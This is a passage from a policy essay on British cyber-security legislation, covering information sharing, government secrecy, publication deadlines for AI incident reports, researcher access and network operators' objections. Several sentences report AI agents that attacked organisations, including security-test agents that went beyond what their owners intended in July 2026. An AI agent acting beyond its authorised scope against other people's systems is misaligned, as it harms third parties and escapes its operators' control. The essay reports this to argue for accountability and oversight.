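According to Telecompaper, the government also proposes to share information abroad only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, Britain's intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This would help keep sensitive details about British infrastructure from hostile states. But AI agents can attack organisations anywhere, and a victim in Japan or Brazil might not hear what a British company had reported. British officials could still warn victims through other channels, but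 outside researchers in those countries would have even less information.

### When the state is silent

Mandatory reporting requires companies to tell the government what they know. This exposes cover-ups by companies but not by the government, and it may make government cover-ups easier by gathering the evidence in one place under officials' control.

Britain already has some reason to worry that officials disclose too little. In November 2026 a House of Lords committee found that the public lacked a full picture of hostile acts by Russia, China and Iran, and told ministers to stop being "squeamish" about describing the threats. The committee also thought the bill covered too little. Martin (2026) notes in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that the bill leaves out most of the public sector. A government department might therefore have no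 duty under the bill to report an incident caused by its own AI agents. Written evidence published by UK Parliament calls this exclusion "an accountability gap" and proposes giving Parliament more information about public bodies' security.

The same bill could require companies to keep quiet about government orders. In August ministers proposed a power to order companies in critical sectors to stop using a particular technology supplier on national security grounds. According to Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, ministers could bar the company from discussing the order and would publish a notice naming the company but not the supplier. If an undisclosed AI incident prompted an order to a power company, outsiders might learn only that the company had received one.

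The AI Security Institute, a government body, told the public about its own agents' attacks within ten days. That set a good precedent, but other agencies may not follow it. EU law already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission, but the Commission would not say when OpenAI had reported its agents' use of the German wiki.

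A publication deadline would reduce this problem. The law could require the regulator to publish a short account of each serious AI incident after, say, 90 days, unless a judge agreed to a delay. The account would not name victims. The law should also let outsiders report what they see. California's 2025 law on frontier AI required the state's emergency office to create a channel for reports from the public as well as from developers, although it exempted developers' reports from the state's public-records law. A researcher who sends in 40 suspicious addresses should at least be entitled to know whether anyone investigated them.

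### The privacy and operators' objections

Any wider permission would affect people who have nothing to do with the incident. A compromised server may hold customers' messages or medical records, and an investigator who looks around it will see some of them. Research access has been misused before. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, used a quiz app to collect Facebook data and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. A few hundred thousand people had installed the app, but it also collected information about their friends, and Facebook later estimated that the consultancy might have obtained data on up to 87 million people.

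Supporters of access can reply that no regulator had vetted Kogan's project, and that Article 40 imposes conditions that Facebook did not. This answers the objection only in part, because a researcher can depart from the approved plan once the data has left the company. A stronger safeguard is to keep the records with their holder and allow only narrow questions, so that the researcher never has a database to lose or misuse.

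Network operators object that the burden would fall on them. A new defence would probably attract more anonymous scanners, and security staff already struggle to tell research probes from hostile ones. Operators also worry that answering researchers' questions would take up staff time, upset customers and reveal how their networks work. The law could address some of these concerns by requiring researchers to register their probes in advance and by reimbursing operators for each search.

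AI makes the operators' objection more serious. Sabeen Malik of the security company Rapid7 told Computer Weekly that defenders need to run automated scans and AI-driven attack tests "at machine speed", which the 1990 Act was never designed for. But the attacks of July 2026 began as security tests whose agents went beyond what their owners intended. A legal defence that covered anything an agent did during well-meant research could excuse the kind of incident independent observers are trying to expose. At a minimum, the person who starts such an agent should remain responsible for what it does to other people's machines.

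These objections are strongest against a general permission to probe, which would burden millions of owners and still leave most of the evidence out of reach, and much weaker against a single approved question about a specific incident. Security researchers have a good case for a broader defence than the British government has offered, because owners need to hear about flaws in their systems. But legislators who want outsiders to detect concealed AI incidents should put more effort into access to records, protection for employees who speak up, and deadlines for publishing official reports.
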